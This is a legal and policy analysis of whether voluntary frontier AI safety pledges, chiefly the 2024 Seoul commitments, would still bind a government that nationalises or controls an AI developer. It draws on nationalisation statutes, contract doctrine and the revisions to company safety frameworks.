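# Whether corporate AI safety pledges bind a state that takes over the company

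## The Seoul commitments and the ways a state can take over an AI company

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary pledges in which AI companies promise to assess and limit the severe risks of their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. The commitments cover "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Only companies signed the pledges, so if a government later owns one of these companies or gives it orders, it is not obvious that anyone is still bound by the company's promises.

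Sixteen organisations initially signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's copy includes the text and the signatories' names. Four more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, when the British government updated its list and MLex (2025) reported the additions.

| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
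| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The country where a company is headquartered determines its "home government". Companies commit to taking that government's advice, where appropriate, on how much risk is too much, and to sharing with it details too sensitive to publish. These commitments assume the government is separate from the company, but after a takeover it would be both adviser and owner. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from Abu Dhabi, already have ties to the state.

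Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company will assess and manage severe risks from its models. The framework centers on thresholds, which are levels of risk or capability at which the company considers the danger intolerable unless mitigated. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The company describes how it tests for these thresholds, before release and where appropriate during training, and which safeguards it will apply as a model approaches one. The safeguards include protecting the model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. The framework also covers what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. If no safeguard brings the risk back down, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model. The framework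 also describes who inside the company is responsible and what part outsiders play in checking.

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed that twelve signatories had published the framework they promised. It listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

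### From a minority stake to a ministry

Here, a takeover is any step that gives a state control of a company, whether through ownership, administration or binding orders. The forms below are listed roughly from lightest to heaviest.

The lightest form of state involvement is a minority stake. In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for 9.9% of its shares. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, Intel described the holding in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. On those terms the stake is not really a takeover, since it gives the government no say in the company's decisions. The rights attached to a share matter more than the size of the stake. At U.S. Steel, for example, the government holds a "golden share" that lets it veto some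 corporate decisions.

A binding order controls a company's conduct without changing its ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that in 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had already judged ready for release. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic also faced sweeping export controls from the Commerce Department, and that the Pentagon, with which it was in dispute over military use, had designated it a supply chain risk. Because the Fable 5 restriction limited access to a model, it did not conflict with a pledge of caution. An order to deploy a model that the company considers too dangerous would be a much harder test of such a pledge.

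In a conservatorship, a public administrator runs the company, and its private shareholders keep their shares but no longer choose the management. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, a US regulator, took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac this way in September 2008.

A state can also buy all the shares, as France did in 2023 when it bought out the remaining private shareholders of the electricity company EDF. The company remains the same legal person after the purchase, with the same contracts and debts.

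In vesting, by contrast, a statute transfers a company's property, and any liabilities the statute lists, to a new owner on a fixed date. Britain's Coal Industry Nationalisation Act of 1946 transferred the country's coal mines to a new public corporation, the National Coal Board, on 1 January 1947. Whether the new owner takes on a promise made by the old company depends on whether the statute lists it.

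In the most complete form of takeover, a ministry absorbs the company and no separate enterprise remains. In 1912 the British Post Office, then a government department, took over the network and staff of the National Telephone Company.

### A state-owned enterprise is not the state

The coal and telephone cases differ in the legal status of the body that took over, which decides much of what happens to old promises. The National Coal Board was a state-owned enterprise. The state controlled it, but it was a separate legal person that made its own contracts and could be sued over them in the ordinary courts. The Post Office was a state organ, part of the state itself like a ministry or an army. In 1912, someone with a contract claim against it had to bring a petition of right, which could go ahead only with the Crown's consent.

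International law makes the same distinction. A state organ's conduct counts as the state's, even when it is commercial. State ownership alone does not normally make an enterprise's conduct the state's. The main exceptions are when the enterprise exercises governmental powers or the state directs the particular act. A government that buys an AI company and keeps it as a separate company therefore retains some legal separation from the company's promises. It loses most of that separation if it merges the company's laboratory into a defence ministry, though it also gains the protections that states have against being sued.

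### Three meanings of "bind"

People who ask whether a pledge would bind the new owner often mean different things by the word.

A pledge binds in domestic law if a court or regulator in some country can order the company to keep it, or make the company pay for breaking it. A contract with an outside testing firm can bind in this way, as can a statute requiring a company to follow the framework it has published.

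A pledge binds a state in international law only if it creates a duty that the state owes to other states. States usually take on such duties by treaty, and sometimes by unilateral declaration, a public statement by which a state acting alone binds itself. Such a duty can exist even if no court can enforce it. A promise by a company based in the state does not by itself create one.

In the looser, political sense, a pledge binds a government if breaking it would make the government lose something it cares about, such as an ally's trust, votes, or the cooperation of the engineers it has just acquired. The Seoul commitments are explicitly voluntary, so they were always going to bind mainly in this way.

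A pledge can bind in one of these senses but not in the others. A ministry might be free under its own law to abandon an agreement with a foreign institute and still face serious political consequences at the next summit. It might also owe another state a duty that its own courts would not enforce.

### Public stakes in AI companies, 2026

Until recently, how a state might take over an AI company was a question for scenario writers. That changed during 2026, mostly because of proposals to share the money from AI with the public. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched the general idea of public participation to President Trump. Trump took up the idea, saying on 5 June that the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but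 Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting a 5% stake in each leading AI company for US sovereign funds.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June, would take ten times as much. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. Sanders put the value of the resulting fund at nearly $7 trillion. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) describes a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would vote the shares to stop company decisions it judged harmful to Americans and to press for ones it judged beneficial. With half the votes in a company,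 rather than a passive stake like the 9.9% in Intel, the commission could insist that the company keep its safety framework, or stop it from doing so.

Before the November midterm elections, TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. The Democrats then won Congress, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his in 2027. The new majority may also be unwilling to support more public shareholding. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who expects the Democrats to investigate the government's existing stakes, which he says the administration acquired without congressional approval.

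Trump has distinguished between nationalising AI companies and taking shares in them. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that when TIME asked him in late September whether he would nationalise the leading AI labs, he said no, but when asked about taking shares in them, he answered "I might". Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in the company.

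By the start of December his attention had moved to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on and also signed the Seoul commitments. He had raised the idea of a stake privately, but not with Nvidia. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* noted a difficulty: the Intel deal converted federal grants into shares, and Nvidia has had no equivalent grants to convert. As far as public reporting shows, no government had taken control of a private frontier AI developer by early December 2026.

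### Control without ownership

Waiting for a formal takeover may be a mistake. Some researchers in AI governance expect "soft nationalization", in which a government gains control over AI companies step by step without needing to own them. They reason that a government wants control over particular things, such as military uses, security against theft, and who gets access to a frontier developer's most dangerous capabilities. It can get each of these through reporting rules, export controls, procurement contracts or security clearances. Buying the company would cost an enormous sum, start years of litigation, and might drive away the staff who make it valuable. They therefore expect officials to add controls one at a time and keep full nationalization as a last resort.

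The record so far fits this reasonably well. The Cairo Review points to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results. A 2026 executive order then set up a voluntary route for companies to give the government access to new models before release. Further steps on the same path would be requiring government permission for certain deployments, and then classified development work inside the companies. According to the article, things that could speed this up include a model with alarming cyber or biological abilities, military dependence on the technology, and a Chinese breakthrough. The article also argues that Beijing has less need to seize private firms because it already has so many ways of steering them. If so, formal ownership is a poor guide to how much control the state has over the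 three Chinese signatories.

Cost and litigation deter a government that sees AI as an important industry from taking over a company outright, but they would probably not deter one that believed a single model could decide a war. The Cairo Review also makes an exception for a sudden jump in capabilities. Still, gradual control seems more likely over the next few years, and it creates a harder problem for anyone relying on a pledge. A vesting statute has a date and a list of liabilities, so a lawyer can look up what passed to the new owner. Under gradual control, nothing passes to a new owner. The company remains the promisor and its framework stays on its website, but an order that outsiders may never see can determine what the company does.

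### Larkfield and its five promises

An invented company makes it easier to test all this. Larkfield is a privately owned frontier developer that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published a safety framework the following winter. It has made five promises:

1. It will not develop or deploy a model above its risk threshold.
2. It will publish its framework, and give reasons whenever it changes it.
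3. It will give a foreign AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) access to new models before release, under a signed agreement.
4. It will secure its model weights against theft.
5. It will have outsiders test its models.

Four of these closely match the Seoul commitments. The promise to the foreign institute goes further, since companies under the commitments consider outside evaluations but do not have to give another country's government access to a model. It is also the only one of Larkfield's five promises that a counterparty has signed.

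Larkfield's home government now takes control of the company, by any of the routes above, and wants to use a model that exceeded the threshold in Larkfield's own tests.

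## What the pledges promise, to whom, and with what legal force

A government that takes over Larkfield does not inherit duties the company never had, so it can abandon any promise the company could have abandoned without legal consequences. Whether a promise binds the government therefore depends partly on how Larkfield worded it and whether anyone could have enforced it before the takeover.

In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, the signatories "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and lawyers use "undertake" to create obligations. But the same sentence calls what follows "voluntary commitments". People also enter contracts voluntarily, so the word alone doesn't rule out a legal duty. However, governments and companies normally use it in such documents to signal that no legal duty exists, and a court would probably understand it that way.

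The signatories then add that their approaches "may evolve in the future", and that they will publish any updates and give reasons for them. These approaches, "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", are meant to achieve three broad outcomes: managing risk effectively, being accountable, and being appropriately transparent. On a literal reading, the signatories commit only to the outcomes and can change anything in the eight paragraphs, including the promise not to deploy. A stricter reader could reply that a promise to stop is worthless if the company can revise it as soon as stopping becomes expensive. The wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, and no court or agency is responsible for deciding.

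| Paragraph | What the companies promise | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Assessment around training, and use of outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds, explain them, and check whether a model has breached them | Input from home governments "as appropriate" |
| III | To explain how they will choose and apply safeguards | No minimum level of protection |
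| IV | To set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to stop if no safeguard is enough | Processes they "intend to follow"; the company judges the remaining risk |
| V | To keep investing in their ability to do all this | No amount or standard |
| VI | To adhere to paragraphs I to V and assign people and resources to the task | Accountability inside the company only |
| VII | To be open about how they implement the commitments | Exceptions for information that would increase risk, and for some commercial secrets |
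| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance | "If at all" |

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. In three of those places, it lets the company decide when outsiders should evaluate a model, advise on thresholds or receive confidential details. A company could comply with paragraph VIII by announcing that no outsiders are involved.

Larkfield's first promise rests on paragraph IV, where the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the firmest language in the document, but it applies only "in the extreme", when safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Larkfield's model exceeded the threshold in the company's own tests, but that triggers the promise only if someone at Larkfield also concludes that no available safeguard would be enough. New managers could look at the same test results, judge the safeguards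 more optimistically, and claim to be keeping the promise.

The companies also never say to whom they owe these commitments. The two governments that announced them did not sign as counterparties or promise anything in return. The text mentions governments, academics, civil society and the public as possible sources of advice or recipients of information. Anyone alleging a breach would first have to explain why they were entitled to enforce the promise.

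### When a public promise binds a private company

There are three main ways in which a private person might try to use such a promise in court.

The first way a pledge could have legal force is as a contract. In common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, a promise becomes a contract if someone accepts it and gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The parties must also intend legal consequences, and the terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether the promisor kept them. A promise to the whole world can meet these conditions. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in December 1892, a company had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The advertisement added that the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its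 sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the product, caught influenza and won her £100.

Unlike the smoke ball company, which promised a fixed sum for a specific act, the AI companies that signed the Seoul pledges asked nobody to do anything. Signing may well have brought them good publicity or a friendlier hearing from regulators, but a benefit counts as consideration only if it is given in exchange for the promise. Neither government promised to hold off regulating. Civil-law countries such as France and South Korea have no doctrine of consideration, so someone suing Mistral AI or Naver would face one less obstacle, but they would still have to show that the company meant to bind itself legally.

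Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even if nobody gave anything in return. An American claimant must show that the company made a clear promise and should have expected people to rely on it, that the claimant reasonably did rely on it, and that only enforcement would avoid injustice. In English law, the doctrine is generally a defence, for instance against a creditor who agreed to accept less and then demands the full amount, and a claimant normally cannot use it as the basis for a lawsuit.

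Even under the more generous American rule, general corporate assurances tend to fail. General Motors obtained tax breaks from Ypsilanti Township in Michigan for its Willow Run plant, and spoke of the jobs the plant would provide. When it decided to move the work elsewhere, a trial judge ordered it to keep production at Willow Run. A Michigan appeals court reversed that order in 1993 because it regarded the company's statements as the usual talk of a business seeking a tax break, not a promise to stay. The township had at least given up tax revenue, and it is hard to think of anyone who gave up something comparable because of the Seoul commitments. A signatory could also argue that it had warned everyone its approach might evolve. A customer who chose Larkfield's model after a specific written assurance about its safeguards would have a better case.

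A claimant suing for negligence doesn't need to enforce the pledge. The claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Suppose Larkfield releases the model, criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family's lawyers could use the safety framework as evidence that Larkfield had foreseen this kind of attack and knew which precautions would reduce the risk. American courts often admit a company's own policies for this purpose, but they generally don't treat a breach of those policies as proof of negligence, since that would leave a company that set itself a high standard worse off than one that set none.

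The family would still face hard arguments over duty and causation, because the criminals chose to act as they did after the release. Negligence gives a general pledge some legal value, probably more than contract or estoppel does. But it is a poor way to stop a deployment in advance, because it normally applies only after someone has been harmed and usually leads to compensation.

### Four classes of pledge

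It helps to sort pledges by the form the company gave them, because this largely decides which of these routes is open.

Bare public statements, including the Seoul text itself, speeches and press releases, are the weakest class of pledge. A published framework is more detailed, so people can compare the company's conduct with the procedure it described, which makes a breach easier to prove and more embarrassing. Legally, though, it is usually still a statement that the company wrote and can rewrite.

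A signed agreement has a counterparty who can object. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to allow testing of their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* relays a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British institute pre-release access by late April 2024. A signed document at least specifies who owes access to whom, but it may still not be a contract, because governments and companies often sign memoranda of understanding that expressly create no legal obligations. Whether Larkfield's agreement with the foreign institute is a contract depends on its terms.

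The strongest promises are those that a statute makes enforceable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for several such laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing it, with civil penalties for violations. If Larkfield is large enough and does business in California, its five promises can be classified as follows.

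| Larkfield's promise | Class | What the class means here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No model above the threshold | Published framework | Larkfield defines the threshold and can redefine it |
| 2. Publish the framework and explain changes | Statute | California law requires both |
| 3. Pre-release access for a foreign institute | Signed agreement | The institute can object to a breach |
| 4. Secure the model weights | Published framework | Larkfield chooses the level of security |
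| 5. Testing by outsiders | Bare public statement | Becomes a signed agreement whenever Larkfield hires a tester |

SB 53 also gives the first and fourth promises some legal force, because it requires a developer to follow the framework it has published. But the developer writes that framework, so California can hold Larkfield to its threshold only until Larkfield changes the threshold and publishes a justification. The second promise is therefore more secure than the first, although the first is the one that would stop a dangerous release.

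Companies have also begun to separate commitments the law covers from those it may not. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. It kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. Anyone relying on a promise therefore needs to check which document contains it, because the statute may not cover a promise that appears only in a voluntary document.

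### What companies did about their White House commitments

The fairest way to judge such pledges in the absence of a takeover is by whether companies kept earlier ones. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments covered several subjects that the Seoul text later addressed, including external testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments were not.

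In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used excerpts from the eight commitments to create 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched the material it had published by the end of 2024 for evidence, and gave a point only if they found enough. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

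The companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The ten of the 16 companies that also signed the Seoul commitments averaged 63%.

The companies scored worst on model weights, the subject of Larkfield's fourth promise. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including the Seoul signatories Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta and Nvidia, and no company scored above two-thirds. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but the body gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure can be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can't exceed about 21%.

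Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. The researchers awarded it because both companies had signed memoranda of understanding that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, so the scores aren't evidence that companies keep signed promises better than unsigned ones.

These numbers measure only public evidence of compliance, and a company might guard its weights well but say little about how, for good security reasons. The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that don't generate audio or images mostly got full marks for labelling such AI-generated content, and Meta got its point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also doesn't show whether a company acted because of its pledge or would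 have done the same without one. Companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that joined that September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the commitments better.

That last problem matters most for a takeover, because if companies mainly keep the promises that suit their business anyway, their past compliance is weak evidence of what will happen under an owner with different priorities. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments came with a mechanism to monitor implementation. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and calls the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. He includes them because he thinks they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

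### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

The clearest test of a pledge like Larkfield's came in February 2026 and involved no government takeover. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said that Anthropic would pause training if a model became capable enough to require stronger security before that security was ready. Anthropic would also withdraw a released model if it could not make the model safe enough. The company presented the policy as helping to satisfy its Seoul commitments.

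Even then, a footnote included an exception. If a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, reasoning that its models would then add little to the overall danger. It would also openly acknowledge the level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now commits to delay development or deployment in only two situations. In the first, it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This commitment lapses once Anthropic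 no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until it could match them. The new version reversed the default, from pausing unless an exception applied to continuing unless one of these two situations arises.

Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The argument is serious and probably sincere. But Anthropic acknowledged that the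 situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment before that situation could test it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider such commitments from any laboratory worthless.

Whether Anthropic also departed from its Seoul commitments depends on how "may evolve" is read. On the literal reading, Anthropic complied, because it changed its approach, published the change and gave reasons. On the stricter reading, it abandoned the refusal in paragraph IV by reserving the right to continue when rivals do. The literal reading seems to fit the text better, though the public probably understood the commitments in the stricter sense.

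In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in circumstances where its policy didn't require it. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. This expresses an intention, and an outsider could hardly ever show that the company had failed to strongly consider a pause.

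Earlier, smaller changes followed the same pattern. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, according to the public log of versions in Anthropic (2026). The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but the same company wrote the rule, detected the breach, assessed its seriousness, and relaxed the rule.

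### Who can change a framework

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that cannot veto the changes. Anthropic must publish the new version and record what changed. Until February 2026 it had to update the public version before a change took effect, but it can now do so on the same day.

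Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a broader reservation, which lets Google change its approach as it learns more. Google expects the framework to "evolve substantially". It can also reach a different decision about a model without amending the framework. Google can consider what other publicly available models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If an equally capable model with few safeguards is already available, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk.

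In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It can do so only if overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That condition narrows the clause, although OpenAI would presumably be the one to judge whether it is met.

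All three companies thus leave room to relax their safeguards because of what competitors do. A government that takes over a developer because it fears losing a race to another country would find the same reasoning in the company's documents, and would control whoever can amend them. Suppose Larkfield's framework has a clause like Anthropic's. Once the government controls the board, it could raise the threshold above the level the new model reached, publish its reasons and release the model the same day. On a literal reading of the Seoul text, Larkfield would have broken neither its first promise nor its second. Unless the agreement behind the third promise lets Larkfield withdraw, the government could not escape that promise in the same way, because changing the agreement would need the foreign institute's consent.

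## How nationalization laws have treated a company's earlier obligations

A legislature can change Larkfield's agreement with the foreign institute without the institute's consent. Governments usually rely on a statute to take over a company, and that statute can specify which of the company's obligations the new owner must perform, which stay with the old company, and which can be cancelled.

None of the statutes behind five British and American takeovers mentions voluntary undertakings. The takeovers were those of the Bank of England, the British coal industry, the bank Northern Rock, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and British Steel. The statutes cover such things as property, debts, contracts and staff, and their drafters probably saw no reason to provide for promises that nobody could enforce. A safety pledge's fate therefore depends on how the law treats whatever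 a takeover statute leaves out, which varies with the form of takeover.

### Buying the shares: the Bank of England and Northern Rock

A state can nationalise a company simply by changing who owns its shares. Section 1 of the *Bank of England Act 1946* transferred all of the Bank's stock to a nominee of the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, "free of all trusts, liabilities and incumbrances". That phrase removed claims on the stock itself, such as those of a lender who had accepted it as security. The Bank remained the same legal person and still owed its own debts, including those to its depositors. *A balancing act in public ownership* (Hewitt, 2026) describes this as the first of the post-war Labour government's eight major nationalisations, and the only one that no later government even partly reversed.

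Section 4 of the *Bank of England Act 1946* also let the Treasury give the Bank any directions it thought necessary in the public interest, after consulting the governor. The Bank's directors went on managing its affairs, subject to those directions. By most accounts the Treasury has never formally used the power. Parliament later exempted monetary policy from it, as the Act's current text shows. A legislature can therefore stop the ministers who control a company from directing it on a particular subject.

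A minister with a similar power over Larkfield could order the company to raise its risk threshold without first replacing the board. But section 4 does not release the Bank from its contracts, so a company that broke a contract because of such a direction would need a defence from elsewhere.

The Treasury also took over Northern Rock by acquiring its shares. The mortgage bank had depended on emergency loans from the Bank of England since September 2007. Section 3 of the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 let the Treasury transfer a bank's shares by order, and the Treasury used this power on 22 February 2008, the day after the Act became law. Northern Rock remained the same company, so its savings accounts, mortgages and employment contracts continued.

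Northern Rock had made an unusual covenant to give about 5% of its pre-tax profits to a charity, the Northern Rock Foundation. After the takeover, the government arranged for the charity to receive at least £15 million a year until 2010. The charity was in a good position to ask for this because it had a legal document and the bank had been its main source of income. Nobody holds a comparable document for a general safety pledge.

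If a state takes over a company by acquiring its shares, and the statute doesn't mention the company's voluntary pledges, the company is still the promisor and the pledges are still voluntary. The new owner can have the company withdraw them by the same procedure the old owner could have used.

That continuity lasts only while the owner keeps the company intact. Section 6 of the 2008 Act allowed the Treasury to transfer a bank's property, rights and liabilities instead of its shares. At the start of 2010, the government split Northern Rock in two. It moved the savings accounts and some of the mortgages to a new company, which it sold to Virgin Money two years later, and left most of the mortgages with the old one. If a government bought Larkfield and later moved its laboratory into a new company, the pledges would stay with the old company unless someone transferred them too.

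### Moving the assets: the coal industry

The Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946 took assets from the colliery companies rather than taking over the companies themselves. Section 5 vested the assets described in the First Schedule in the National Coal Board, without individual deeds, and freed them from any charge that secured a debt. Section 6 let either side ask for patents and registered designs to pass as well, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. The companies continued to exist, with whatever the Act had not taken and a right to compensation. Powell Duffryn, one of the largest, became an engineering and trading group.

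Under section 7, contracts of the kinds described in the Second Schedule took effect "in favour of and against the Board", so the Board received both their benefits and their burdens. Cumbria Archives records that the employment contracts of 800 or more private collieries passed to the Board. Section 37 left pensions to be dealt with by regulations. A contract outside the Schedule stayed with the colliery company, even if the company no longer had the mine needed to perform it.

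The Board could also disclaim contract terms that would otherwise have passed to it, if the company had agreed or varied them on or after 1 August 1945. That was six days after a Labour government that was committed to nationalising the mines took office. The Board had twelve months from the date it would have become liable to notify the other parties that it objected to a term. It had to believe either that the term had not been reasonably necessary for the purposes in the Second Schedule, or that the company had agreed to it "with unreasonable want of prudence". The other parties could take the matter to an arbitrator, but they needed the minister's consent if the contract was for personal services.

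Section 7(5) discharged a disclaimed obligation, along with whatever the other party owed in return, so the obligation did not go back to the colliery company. The date suggests Parliament worried that owners who expected to lose their mines might agree to extravagant contracts at the Board's expense. A government could apply the same rule to an AI developer that signed a testing agreement once a takeover looked likely, especially if it suspected the company of trying to limit what the government could do.

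A voluntary pledge is neither an asset nor a contract, so under an Act like this one it would stay with the old company without anyone having to disclaim it. Larkfield would still be promising not to deploy dangerous models, but it would no longer have any models to deploy.

The coal Act did give the new owner duties of its own. Section 1(4) required the Board to direct its policy towards, among other things, the safety, health and welfare of its employees. These duties bound the Board because Parliament had imposed them, regardless of what the colliery owners had promised.

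### Conservatorship: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 allowed the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to become conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Under the main rules, in 12 U.S.C. § 4617, the agency succeeds to the rights and powers of the company and of its shareholders, directors and officers as soon as it is appointed. The company remains a legal person with its own debts, but the agency can make any decision that the board could have made.

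The company's contracts continue until the conservator acts on them. Under section 4617(d), it can repudiate a contract that it considers burdensome if it also decides that repudiation will promote the orderly administration of the company's affairs. It must decide within a reasonable period after its appointment. If it repudiates a contract, the other party can claim damages only for direct losses, not for lost profits or opportunities. The Act has special rules for leases, service contracts and some financial contracts. It also generally lets the conservator enforce a contract even if a clause would end the contract when a conservator is appointed.

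A conservator does not need to repudiate a voluntary pledge. It has the board's powers, so it can amend the company's safety framework or stop following it, and no one can claim damages because the pledge was never a contract.

The agency is also unusually well protected from the courts. Under section 4617(f), courts may not "restrain or affect" the agency's exercise of its powers as conservator unless section 4617 allows it or the agency's director requests it. Other parts of the section exempt the conservator from supervision by any other federal or state agency and from penalties and fines.

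The Supreme Court considered this protection in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). The US Treasury had committed large sums to keep the two companies solvent, and in return they paid it a fixed dividend. In 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with one that took almost everything the companies were worth above a small reserve. Shareholders argued that a conservator must preserve a company's assets, and that the FHFA was giving them away.

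All nine justices rejected that argument. Justice Alito explained that under this Act a conservator may rehabilitate a company in a way that benefits the agency and the public it serves, even if this is not in the company's best interests. The agency had therefore acted within its powers, so section 4617(f) barred the courts from setting aside the new dividend. Courts can still intervene if a conservator exceeds its powers, but the Act defines those powers so broadly that this would be hard to show.

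The Court also held that Congress could not protect the agency's director from dismissal by the president, and President Biden replaced the director the same day. If Congress created a conservator for AI companies with the same structure, a president who wanted a model released could dismiss a conservator who insisted on the company's threshold.

Shareholders did better when they sued for damages. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that section 4617(f) did not bar certain contract claims for damages, and in 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million on a claim based on the contractual terms of their shares.

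The 2008 Act covers only Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, so Congress would have to pass a new law to put an AI developer into a similar conservatorship. The new law could copy the power to repudiate contracts without the protection from the courts, or the reverse.

### Orders without ownership: British Steel in 2025

In April 2025 the British government took control of British Steel without acquiring any of the company. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, had decided that the Scunthorpe plant was no longer financially viable. NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye* (2026) explains that the plant was the last in the country that could make steel from scratch. Parliament passed an emergency law to keep it running.

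Section 2 of the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister direct how a steel company uses assets that have gone out of use or may do so. The directions can require the company to enter into agreements, appoint officers or hand over information. The Act's explanatory notes add that a minister might require the company to rescind or vary contracts of any kind. Disobeying a direction without reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

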